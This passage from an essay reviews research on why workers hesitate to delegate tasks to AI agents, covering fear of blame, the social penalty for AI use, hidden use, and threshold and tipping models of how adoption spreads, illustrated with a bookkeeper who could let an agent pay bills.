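Players could also ignore the AI and make their own move on any turn. The researchers did not tell them that the AI was better at the game than people, though it was. In simulations, three AI players achieved 59.5% of the maximum possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study.

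When asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Players used the three more evenly than this, turning to the advisor for 55% of their proposals, the delegate for 49% and the coach for 43%.

Groups with the delegate had a gain 8.4 percentage points higher than the earlier all-human groups, compared with 2.6 points higher for groups with the coach and 0.6 for groups with the advisor. But the delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). The average gain per player was also about 16% higher with the delegate, but this was not significant either (p = 0.20).

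Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the advisor's proposals before submitting them, often making the trades smaller, and only 31% revised their offer after hearing from the coach. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Accepted trades that the AI had helped to propose were worth about the same with the advisor (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Trades that people proposed on their own differed more, at 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. The AI's good offers may have encouraged better ones from everybody else, or stronger players may have chosen to play by hand when the alternative was the delegate. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice. Chance may also have contributed to the result,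 since delegate groups did slightly better than the all-AI groups in the simulations even though people made half the proposals themselves.

The experiment is still useful here because players could not see whether the others were using AI, so they could not think less of one another for delegating. Even so, more than twice as many people preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate, and many of them said they liked keeping control.

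Zhu and colleagues think algorithm aversion is the simplest explanation, because people preferred a version they could override to a better one they couldn't. But the players didn't know the second version was better, and those who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. Keeping a veto over an untested agent is sensible, and it cost them little, since bonuses averaged $4.50 and a 16% gain would have been worth about 70 cents. The experiment shows that people want control even when nobody is watching, but it doesn't show that they would give up much to keep it.

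### Fear of blame

A bookkeeper who won't let an agent pay bills because she fears blame for its mistakes has both a private and a social reason. Blame for losing €4,800 is an ordinary consequence of failure, which she would also face if she had mistyped the account number herself. But her manager may blame her more if an agent made the mistake, because he thinks a careful bookkeeper pays bills herself. That extra blame comes from a social norm, but unlike the social penalty, it arises only when something goes wrong.

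To separate the two kinds of blame, suppose that she and the agent each let an error through on 1% of Fridays. Proof that the agent never makes mistakes wouldn't separate them, because it would remove both. With equal error rates, she faces ordinary blame equally often whether or not she delegates, so it gives her no reason to refuse. Since delegating would save her 35 minutes each Friday, she should do it unless the extra blame for an error would be worse for her than losing 3,500 minutes, or about 58 hours.

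If the agent lets errors through on 2% of Fridays and an ordinary mistake causes her 20 hours of trouble, she loses an average of 12 minutes a week to the additional mistakes. This private loss offsets about a third of the gain. Extra blame equivalent to more than about 19 hours of trouble per mistake would cancel the rest, and only the reluctance caused by that extra blame would count as hesitation.

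Her employer could remove the extra blame by announcing that it will hold the person responsible for a payment equally accountable for a mistake, whether that person or an agent made it. Excusing workers for all agent errors would create the problem in Huang and colleagues' model, where workers delegate too much because failure has too little consequence for them. Zhu and colleagues note that firms often have no clear rule for dividing blame among the user, the AI system and its developers.

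Few bookkeepers know how often they make mistakes, let alone how often an agent would. A bookkeeper who says she would look careless if the agent got a payment wrong may also suspect that it would make more mistakes than she does.

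## The social penalty for relying on AI

Studies have found that people think less of colleagues who take advice from AI or draft with it, even when the work is good, and that workers who expect this penalty use AI less. There is much less evidence on how people judge somebody who delegates a whole task to an agent.

### How people judge AI users

The best-known evidence is *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), which reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) reports that those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, more replaceable and less competent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others what they had used.

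Workers who fear being judged for using AI seem to be right. When 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees, they rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those who got other help or no help. Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the descriptions, and the penalty did not depend on any of them.

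Giving an imaginary employee a low rating has no consequences for the rater, so another experiment tied participants' pay to their judgments. Acting as hiring managers, they chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, and their pay depended on how well their candidate did a task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't use it either. Those who used AI often were more likely to prefer the daily user, so part of the effect may be a preference for people like oneself.

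All these raters were judging a stranger. A manager who has worked with the bookkeeper for ten years already knows whether she is lazy, and Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker between people who know each other.

Software engineers have shown the same bias even when they could review the finished work. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes an experiment by the marketing researcher Phyliss Jia Gai and colleagues, in which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical Python code. The researchers told some of them that the author had used AI and others that the author had not. Both groups thought equally well of the code, but on an 11-point scale they rated the author's competence at 6.18 when told that the author had used AI and 6.80 when told otherwise.

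That is a drop of about 9%, or 0.31 standard deviations, which puts the typical author who used AI below about 62% of those who didn't. The drop was 0.83 points for women and about half that, 0.41 points, for men, although Gai describes men as escaping the penalty in HR Reporter's *Competence penalty*. Reviewers also estimated that women had contributed 35% of the work on code written with AI, compared with 40% for men.

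Studies of other kinds of work have found similar results. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, even if the AI had only proofread the work. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people reduce the pay of workers who use AI. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers are less inclined to help someone who works with AI because they see that person as dependent on it.

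Customers react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read fictional advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. An accountant whose clients feel the same has a commercial reason to avoid AI as well as a social one.

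### What workers do when others can see

These judgements slow adoption only if workers expect them and change their behaviour. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in a real job. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "truck". For each picture, the worker chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to the AI's answer. The AI was right 85% of the time, while the workers' first answers were right about 55% of the time.

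Almog offered 30% of the workers a second job at double the pay, partly on the basis of scores from a human-resources specialist. A third of the workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. They switched on 26.2% of pictures, compared with 30.5% for workers whose switching was private, or about 14% less often. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

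Workers whose switching was visible did not make up for the lost advice by working harder or by choosing better when to take it. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. Almog also simulated cancelling a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose switching was private. Those workers' gains from AI fell to almost exactly the level of the visible group, so being watched had not made people any better at telling good advice from bad.

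The workers had little obvious reason to rely less on the AI. Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be at the same task, with the same AI. He also told half of those whose switching was visible that the specialist knew about their strong record on Upwork. This reassurance made no detectable difference, as reliance fell by 4.6 percentage points with it and by 4.0 without it. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

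To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their profiles would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would not mention AI, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% when it would also show whether they had relied on AI more than average. Effort was the most popular choice in both cases, but when their AI use would be visible, the workers' added worry was mainly about looking unsure of themselves.

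The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. Almog rehired some of them and had 93 score the profiles of other workers. The evaluators' bonus depended on how accurate their eventual partner was in the second job. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a score slightly more than one more wrong answer did. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a statistically significant effect of reliance, 69 gave lower scores for more reliance.

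Almog's model shows how a worker should respond to such a deduction. Suppose she thinks her own answer has a probability p of being right, and the AI's answer has a probability κ. If nobody can see what she does, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If an evaluator deducts λ points for reliance for every point awarded for accuracy, she should switch only when

p < κ − λ

With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, the cut-off falls from 85% to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure that a blurred shape is a bear would keep her answer, even though the AI is right far more often. The freelancers seem to have been less cautious, switching 56% of the time instead of 64% when the AI disagreed with them. Perhaps they expected a milder deduction than they later imposed on others, or were rarely between 49% and 85% sure.

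The deduction may reflect more than prejudice. Accuracy over 50 pictures is a noisy measure of skill, and someone who reaches 80% by switching often is probably worse at judging pictures than someone who reaches it alone. But the second job came with the same AI, so that difference should have mattered little.

Gai and colleagues looked for the same fear in engineers at a large company where AI use was optional. The company had installed an AI coding assistant on every work computer and promoted it for a year, yet only 41% of its 28,698 engineers ever used it, including 43% of men and 31% of women. In a separate survey, 919 engineers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a manager who knew they used AI would think less of their coding ability. Among those who expected hardly any penalty, 61% had used AI, compared with 33% of those who answered above 4.

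This gap is a correlation, so fear may not have caused it. Someone who has used the assistant for months without losing her manager's respect has learned that there is little to fear, and engineers who dislike AI may assume that their managers dislike it too. Almog's experiment avoids this problem because he randomly chose whose switching would be visible.

### Hidden use

Workers who fear the penalty can also use AI without disclosing it. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas, which found that people under-report their AI use even in a university survey, where little is at stake. In another sign of this, about 30% of workers in Almog's own experiment asked him to leave how much they relied on AI out of their feedback. He had given them the choice because his university's ethics committee worried that publishing this information could harm them.

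People also seem more willing to use outside help when no human will judge the result. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants did a writing task that either a person or an AI would assess. Those with an AI assessor pasted in text, a sign of outside help, twice as often. The researchers link this to participants expecting people to disapprove of tools such as ChatGPT. Another possible explanation is that participants cared less about impressing a machine.

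Freelancers have particular reason to hide AI use, because their next job depends on clients' opinions. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) cites research in which evaluators marked novices down more heavily than established professionals for work that seemed to come from AI. If this is right, being open about AI use is riskier for novices, who have less of a reputation to protect them.

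Gai told HR Reporter that forcing employees to disclose AI use would probably lead some to stop using it and others to lie. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research organisation, disagreed in the same article, arguing that openness matters for now because there is so little guidance on AI. Almog's experiment supports Gai's prediction about behaviour, since participants relied on AI less when their use of it was visible. But an employer may want to know which payments an agent made, even if asking has drawbacks.

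Surveys probably undercount AI use because some workers hide it, so the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs in early 2026 may be higher than the 43% who reported doing so. Usage records kept by suppliers such as Anthropic don't have this problem. If workers become more willing to admit to using AI, surveys will also show adoption growing faster than it is.

### What softens the penalty

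Raters who use AI are often more lenient. In Gai's experiment, engineers who had not adopted AI rated an author's competence 0.90 points lower when the author had used it, while engineers who had adopted it gave no measurable penalty. Men who had not adopted AI gave the largest penalty, 1.79 points, to women who used it.

Butler and colleagues ran a similar test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the 447 engineers who took part said they used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, which the researchers randomly labeled as written by a junior or very senior author, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, but they rated the author of identical code as more competent when that author was labeled very senior.

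The researchers' estimate is precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai's team found, but not a small one. It is also unclear how many reviewers noticed the AI label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code, because the researchers did not ask each one. Some did notice, since 28 of the 238 written comments the researchers checked mentioned AI when the author had supposedly used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, which makes its engineers an unusually sympathetic audience.

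People who use AI themselves don't always judge others more leniently for using it. Almog's evaluators had all done the same job with the same AI, and they still marked workers down for relying on it. In the study of family doctors, younger people penalised AI use more than older people did, though they are presumably more used to it. The Almog and Microsoft results may differ because Microsoft's reviewers saw only whether the author had used AI, while Almog's evaluators saw how much each worker had relied on it. People may accept that a colleague uses AI but still object to heavy reliance. If so, the penalty for adopting AI could disappear while a penalty for delegating heavily remained.

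The penalty also depends on the kind of task. In the last of their four experiments, Reif and colleagues had 1,006 people assess candidates for work that was either manual, such as writing notes by hand, or digital, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital work, and raters thought AI users slightly better suited to it. Similarly, the University of Kent paper *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that using AI for practical tasks, such as writing code or organising a schedule, attracted far less criticism than using it for social tasks that express care for another person.

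Paying invoices is a digital, practical task, so the bookkeeper's penalty should be near the low end. It might rise if she let the agent apologise to the timber supplier for a late payment.

What others do also changes how people feel about using AI. In Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), *Would I regret being different?*, UK residents imagined being a new analyst at a consulting firm. The analyst sees that the boss or colleagues usually turn to either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and then follows that example or goes against it. The client always dislikes the resulting report. Participants rated how much they would regret their choice.

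Participants expected to feel more regret after going against the norm than following it, and more after using AI than after asking the senior analyst. The extra regret from using AI was smaller where AI was the norm. Whether the boss or colleagues set the example made no significant difference.

Because the story always ends in failure, the study tests the fear of blame better than it tests the penalty for successful AI use. Participants also blamed the AI less than the senior analyst, and the researchers think this explains part of the extra regret. An employee who took bad advice from an AI keeps most of the blame, which they could have shared with a colleague who gave the same advice.

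### What managers can do

Managers decide who gets promoted and which tools a team may use, so they can influence AI use even if their example counts for no more than a colleague's. Whether they encourage AI depends partly on what they hear about it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the UK one of three two-minute videos. The videos covered research on productivity gains from AI, evidence that AI displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

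The video about job losses reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with a neutral video. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, instead of the one in two expected if it had no effect. Roughly half of the drop came from seeing fewer benefits in AI, and half from seeing more risks. The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because most managers already believed in the gains; over 70% felt positive about AI at the start. But it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

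The video about job losses also led these managers to plan for less hiring, so they were not simply protecting their staff and seem to have become more cautious in general. The researchers measured intentions shortly after a short video, and the effect may fade. Still, the result suggests that news about job losses can lead managers who have no objection to AI users to slow adoption. This would be a separate cause from the social penalty and from private doubts about whether the agent works.

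*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week. Only 26% of workers strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy, up from 15% in 2024.

Workers were more likely to see a clear strategy where managers gave useful feedback and employees trusted their leaders. Makridis suggests that employees infer the strategy from how managers behave more than from official documents. For example, a bookkeeper whose manager asks what the agent got wrong last week, and uses the answer, can tell without reading a policy that it is acceptable to use the agent and report its mistakes.

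Good management can't account for all 27 points. Firms that depend on AI are more likely to have a strategy and to hire people who like using AI, and someone who uses AI daily is more likely to have heard of the strategy. Workers at a firm with a clear strategy also know which tools it permits, so they needn't worry about breaking the rules or looking lazy.

Makridis also compared the same people over time, and people who changed employers, which removes some of these problems. Those comparisons are more about how workers feel than how much they use AI. Among people who changed jobs, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with a 0.27 standard deviation rise in burnout, and a clear strategy offset most of that rise.

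Encouragement from management also has limits. The company that Gai studied had a team dedicated to promoting its coding assistant, yet 59% of its engineers did not try it in the first year. Gai recommends that executives use AI in front of their staff and talk about how it helped them.

### From taking advice to delegating

None of these experiments tested the delegation of consequential tasks. Almog's freelancers made every final choice themselves. In the code studies, a human author was responsible for the code, and Butler and colleagues think this may help explain why they found no penalty. The penalty for delegating such tasks could be larger or smaller, depending on what raters object to.

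The social penalty for delegating to an agent would probably be larger if observers object to people taking credit for work they didn't do. Gai's reviewers thought that engineers who used AI had contributed only 35% to 40% of the work, and for a payment that an agent handled alone, the figure might be close to zero. But credit can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers gave women less credit than men, and controlling for this did not remove the gap between men's and women's competence ratings.

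Delegation would also worsen the fear revealed by Almog's freelancers that they would seem to lack confidence in their own judgement. Someone who edits an AI's draft shows some judgement, but a bookkeeper who lets an agent decide which bills to pay shows it only when she sets the agent's limits or steps in, and colleagues may never see her do either.

Delegation is also harder to hide. The bookkeeper can use her phone to ask a chatbot about an invoice, but an agent that pays bills leaves a log, and the payment may appear in the accounts under the agent's name. Almog points out that AI advice already leaves a more lasting record than a conversation with a colleague. With agents, the record also covers every action they take.

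Managers delegate as part of their job, and nobody thinks a finance director is lazy because she doesn't enter payments herself. An employee who chooses an agent, sets its spending limit and reads its log is doing some of the same work, and colleagues may come to see it as supervision. Butler and colleagues' finding that reviewers favour senior authors suggests that high-ranking people could lose less by delegating. A junior bookkeeper lacks that status, and the firm hired her to enter payments. Reif and colleagues' raters also judged help from AI more harshly than help from a coworker, so delegating to a machine doesn't bring the same respect as directing people.

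The penalty could also shrink if raters mainly dislike not knowing who did the work. Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust an autonomous AI agent more than a human who discloses using AI for the same task, because it is unclear who is responsible when a human and an AI share the work. Full delegation would remove that ambiguity. But their comparison concerns trust in the agent, and people might trust an agent to pay bills while still thinking less of the bookkeeper who uses it.

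An older experiment on autonomous machines suggests a larger penalty. In a study described by Butler and colleagues, the computer scientist Yu Huang and colleagues scanned the brains of software engineers reviewing code changes, some of them labelled as the work of a machine acting alone. The engineers rejected these changes more often than those labelled as human work, and admitted to a bias against machines about three times as large as their gender bias. The study predates large language models, and engineers who have since worked with capable agents may judge differently.

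Experiments from 2026 come closer to studying agents but do not test delegation. *The New Social Image* (2026) varied how competent and proactive an AI teammate called TAI was, to test the effect on people's views of themselves and their colleagues. In one script, TAI keeps interrupting a planning meeting with bad ideas, such as checking paper feedback forms that the team stopped using eight months earlier. TAI resembles an agent more than a chatbot does because it speaks up without being asked, but it only makes suggestions, which the team lead can turn down.

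Most earlier work measured attitudes, but *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) tests whether people would give up their own money to punish peers who hand mental work to AI. This matters for delegation because a manager's low opinion affects a bookkeeper's choice mainly if the manager acts on it. This kind of offloading is closer to delegation than proofreading is, but the language model still produces work for a person to submit and has no authority to send a payment.

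Researchers could easily test whether managers object to delegation in general or only to delegating to AI. They could show managers the records of three bookkeepers with the same error rate: one pays every bill herself, one has a junior clerk do it, and one lets an agent pay bills under €5,000 and checks its log on Fridays. If managers marked down both bookkeepers who delegate, they would be objecting to delegation in general, but if they marked down only the one using the agent, they would be objecting to AI. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable guess is that delegating to AI carries a larger penalty than taking its advice for junior staff, whose standing depends on doing the task, and a smaller one for people who already supervise others.

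### How much the penalty slows delegation

Workers in Almog's study cut their reliance on AI by about 14%. Suppose the same happened across the economy, so that at every date agents completed 14% fewer consequential tasks than they otherwise would. The Census figures fit an S-curve with a growth rate of about 0.5 a year, on which delegation would grow by roughly 65% a year in the early stages. At that speed, a 14% reduction would delay delegation by less than four months. If the penalty never went away, the ceiling on delegation would also be 14% lower.

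Gai's survey suggests an effect of a similar size on adoption. Each extra point of expected penalty on the seven-point scale was associated with 24% lower odds of having used AI. But the average answer was only about 1.85, less than a point above the minimum. If fear of a penalty caused the whole relationship and then vanished, the typical engineer's chance of using AI would rise from about 55% to 61%, or about six months' growth on the same curve. Some engineers may have understated their fear, but it still seems unlikely to explain most of the 59% who had never opened the assistant.

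Almog thinks his estimate is too low for ordinary workplaces, because he told workers that only accuracy counted, and managers judge people on many other things. This seems right for a bank clerk who hopes for promotion. But his workers were strangers to the person scoring them, which may have made the penalty matter more than it would between colleagues. The 14% is also an average for small, separate choices about blurred pictures, where ignoring the AI led to at most one wrong label.

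People can ignore one recommendation in seven, but letting an agent release payments is closer to an all-or-nothing choice. The bookkeeper would gain 35 minutes a week by delegating, before allowing for failures. If she would give up 20 minutes a week to avoid the loss of standing, she still delegates everything, but if she would give up 40, she delegates nothing. A modest penalty could therefore stop some people completely and not affect others. If the gain varied evenly from nothing to two hours a week across many bookkeepers, a penalty equivalent to 20 minutes a week would stop one in six, and one equivalent to an hour would stop half.

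The penalty hasn't stopped people from using AI. According to Makridis, the share of American employees who used it at least several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026, and most of the growth after 2024 came from occasional users becoming frequent ones. The experiments that found a penalty date from the same years, so millions of workers came to rely on AI more while many of their colleagues still thought less of people who did.

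## How adoption depends on how many others have adopted

A bookkeeper who is the first in her trade to let an agent pay bills will probably meet more disapproval than one who follows thousands of others. The experiments in which raters marked down AI users measured this disapproval at a single moment, but it may shrink as delegation becomes common. If it does, each person who starts delegating makes it slightly easier for the next. Adoption could then stay near zero for a long time before rising very quickly.

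### One hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much such a process depends on exactly who is in the group. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group that must act before she does, the point at which her benefits from acting begin to exceed her costs. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, one because she gains little and the other because she fears disapproval.

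His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if no one else is rioting. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join a single rioter, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

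The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r.

A small change in how much thresholds vary can also change the outcome, even without a gap like the missing person with a threshold of 1. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When their standard deviation is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot, but just above that the number jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is the same in both crowds. A survey that measured only bookkeepers' average attitude to agents could therefore miss the variation that determines how many adopt them.

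Chance can also make similar groups behave differently. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds for joining a riot range from 0% to 99%, with 1% of people at each percentage. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody riots. In another 14%, one person riots and nobody is willing to be second. So more than half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, even though they all come from the same population. If offices are like these crowds, one accounting firm may delegate heavily while a very similar firm next door hardly delegates at all.

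Friends can also affect whether a person joins. Somebody with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting stays out. But if 15 of her 20 friends are among the 48, and she counts each friend twice, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in.

Real groups may be less fragile than the crowd in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes threshold cascades less sensitive to such accidents, and therefore more predictable. This is probably because somebody occasionally acts before reaching her threshold, which fills a small gap in the thresholds. This happens often in offices. For example, a bookkeeper might let the agent pay one week's bills because she is on holiday.

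### Similar curves from different causes

*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) distinguishes three ways in which earlier adopters bring in later ones. In contagion, a bookkeeper adopts an agent through contact with someone who has one. In social influence, she adopts once enough people around her have, as in Granovetter's threshold model. In social learning, she waits until other people's results convince her that the agent pays the right accounts. A published record of a million correct payments would therefore speed up social learning but do little for social influence.

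Young argues that each mechanism leaves a "footprint" on the adoption curve. Contagion leaves the simplest one, a percentage growth rate that can only fall, because the most receptive people adopt first and adopters meet fewer and fewer people who have yet to adopt. Under social influence, the rate can rise when a few adopters lead many people with similar thresholds to adopt. Learning can also speed up growth as evidence accumulates. Young illustrates the approach with Ryan and Gross's data on hybrid corn.

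Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, are less hopeful about inferring causes from adoption curves. They compare social learning with a model in which economic differences, rather than social influence, lead people to adopt at different times. Both explanations fit the usual adoption curve and the usual pattern of geographic spread. They conclude that researchers need other information to tell how much each explanation contributes.

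These positions are compatible if the data are good enough. Young's footprints are small changes in the growth rate early in the curve, and a survey as noisy as the Census Bureau's may obscure them. Frequent improvements in agents would obscure them further, because growth could then speed up without any influence from colleagues.

### Thresholds and the social penalty

A worked example combines Granovetter's thresholds with the social penalty. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no survey.

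Suppose that bookkeepers differ in how much they would gain by letting an agent pay bills, and that the gain varies evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 hours a week, after allowing for checking and for failures. Delegating also costs them standing, again measured by the time a bookkeeper would give up to avoid the loss. This penalty is 1.2 hours a week when nobody else delegates and falls steadily as others join:

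penalty = 1.2 × (1 − x)

Here x is the share of bookkeepers who already delegate. Each bookkeeper delegates if her gain is larger than the penalty.

When nobody else delegates (x = 0), even the keenest bookkeeper would gain 0.9 hours from delegating and lose 1.2 to the penalty, so nobody starts. The bookkeeper at the furniture maker gains 35 minutes, or 0.58 hours. Her threshold is 51%, the share of others who must delegate before the penalty falls below her gain.

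The share of bookkeepers willing to delegate when x already do is

(0.9 − penalty) / 0.4 = 3x − 0.75

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. At x = 37.5%, the penalty is 0.75 hours, and exactly 37.5% of bookkeepers gain that much or more. On either side of this point the outcome is completely different. If 40% delegate, perhaps after a free trial, then 45% are willing, then 60%, and then everyone. If 35% delegate, some of them find that it isn't worth the disapproval and stop. The share drops to 30%, then 15%, then zero.

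Better agents lower the share at which this happens. The table shows what follows if every bookkeeper's gain rises by the same amount.

| Rise in every gain (hours a week) | Gains then run from | Share beyond which everyone follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0% |

In the last row, the keenest bookkeeper's gain equals the full penalty, so she can adopt even if no one else has, and adoption then spreads to everyone. If agents improved gradually over several years, adoption would stay at zero throughout and then reach 100% almost at once. An S-curve fitted to the years before the jump would not have predicted it.

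Adoption jumps because the penalty falls by 1.2 hours as delegation spreads from nobody to everybody, while the gains differ by only 0.4 hours across bookkeepers. Each additional 1% of adopters therefore brings in another 3%. If the gains had the same average, 0.7 hours, but ran evenly from −0.3 to 1.7 because the agent was useless to some bookkeepers and very useful to others, a quarter of them would delegate straight away and adoption would settle at 62.5%. Each improvement of 0.1 hours would then add 12.5 percentage points until everyone had joined, so adoption would grow fast but without a jump.

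The example also assumes that the penalty disappears once everyone delegates. That fits the results from Microsoft's engineers but not those from Almog's evaluators. Suppose instead that half of the penalty, 0.6 hours, remains however many people delegate. Then even if everyone delegates at first, a quarter of bookkeepers gain less than 0.6 hours and stop. That raises the penalty for the rest, and the share delegating falls from 100% to 75%, then 37.5%, then zero.

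The assumption that least fits what is known about 2026 is that the penalty starts out larger than anyone's gain. Many people already let agents act alone, and both Almog's 14% reduction and the mild fears in Gai's survey suggest a smaller penalty. Something like the example could still happen in some parts of the economy, such as among junior staff hired to do the very task they would be delegating.

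### Experiments on tipping

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a minority can overturn a norm, using norms created for the experiment. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, the members of a group met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face on the screen. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

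The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, no matter what others used. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the ordinary members switched. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one and took over in the other, which had a single extra confederate.

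The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point for these groups fell within that narrow range. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal value. In their model, the tipping point rises when people remember more past encounters, because it then takes more new encounters to outweigh the old ones. Their participants also had no attachment to either name, and money was the only reason to conform.

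A minority that never gives up needs fewer members to get others to follow than one whose members drop out when the penalty is too high. In the worked example, 37.5% of bookkeepers have to delegate before the rest follow, because those who lose by delegating stop. If the early adopters kept delegating anyway, just over 25% would be enough, since the keenest of the other bookkeepers has a threshold of 25%. This matches Centola's figure only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Persistence makes early adopters more effective, but people who delegate because an agent saves them half an hour may have little reason to put up with disapproval for the sake of others.

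*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU article by the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, describes an experiment that comes closer to a norm people want to leave. In its 54 societies of 20 people, everyone at first preferred option A. Preferences then drifted until nearly everyone preferred B, and all the participants knew this was happening. But anyone who chose differently from the majority paid a penalty.

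In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, none of six societies moved to option B when switching was worthwhile only after 43% had switched, and the share who tried never passed 20%. Raising the benefit of B lowered the required share to 30%, and reducing the penalty lowered it to 23%. Eleven of the twelve societies in those two conditions moved to B. The threshold model correctly predicted whether a society would change in 96% of cases.

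In another six societies, the participants set the penalty themselves. They could have chosen tolerance, but five of the six stayed with A. Supporters of A set high penalties at first, and then people who preferred B did the same to avoid a messy transition. This suggests that offices may not relax their norms even when most staff privately favour delegation.

Other studies' estimates of the tipping point range from 3.5% to 40%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) tried to explain this variation with a model in which people interact in groups instead of pairs. In the model, a very small minority could be enough to change a convention, and group size affected the result in complicated ways. In *Emergent social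 conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), AI agents played a naming game, and the tipping point ranged from 2% to 67% depending on which language model they used.

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, averaged published results from cases in which a minority grew into a majority. The average size of the minority was 24% in models and 27% in experiments, within a range of 10% to 43%. Because these cases were all successes, the averages don't measure how often minorities succeed. Everall and colleagues accept that some settings may have no tipping point.

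Tipping can also fail in a setting where it normally works. Around the 2020 American elections, researchers had groups settle on a shared choice, then changed the payoffs for half of the members so that they did better with the opposite choice. Groups whose options had neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm, according to *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points*. Other groups had partisan political images as labels, which did not affect anyone's pay. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable* reports that in these groups the payoff change had no measurable effect on the members whose own payoffs stayed the same.

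The groups with neutral labels did tip, which is consistent with Centola's result. But the findings suggest that his result may not hold where people see the choice as part of who they are. An accountant who thinks that checking every figure is what makes her an accountant may not follow colleagues who delegate, even if most of them do.

### Why one example may not be enough

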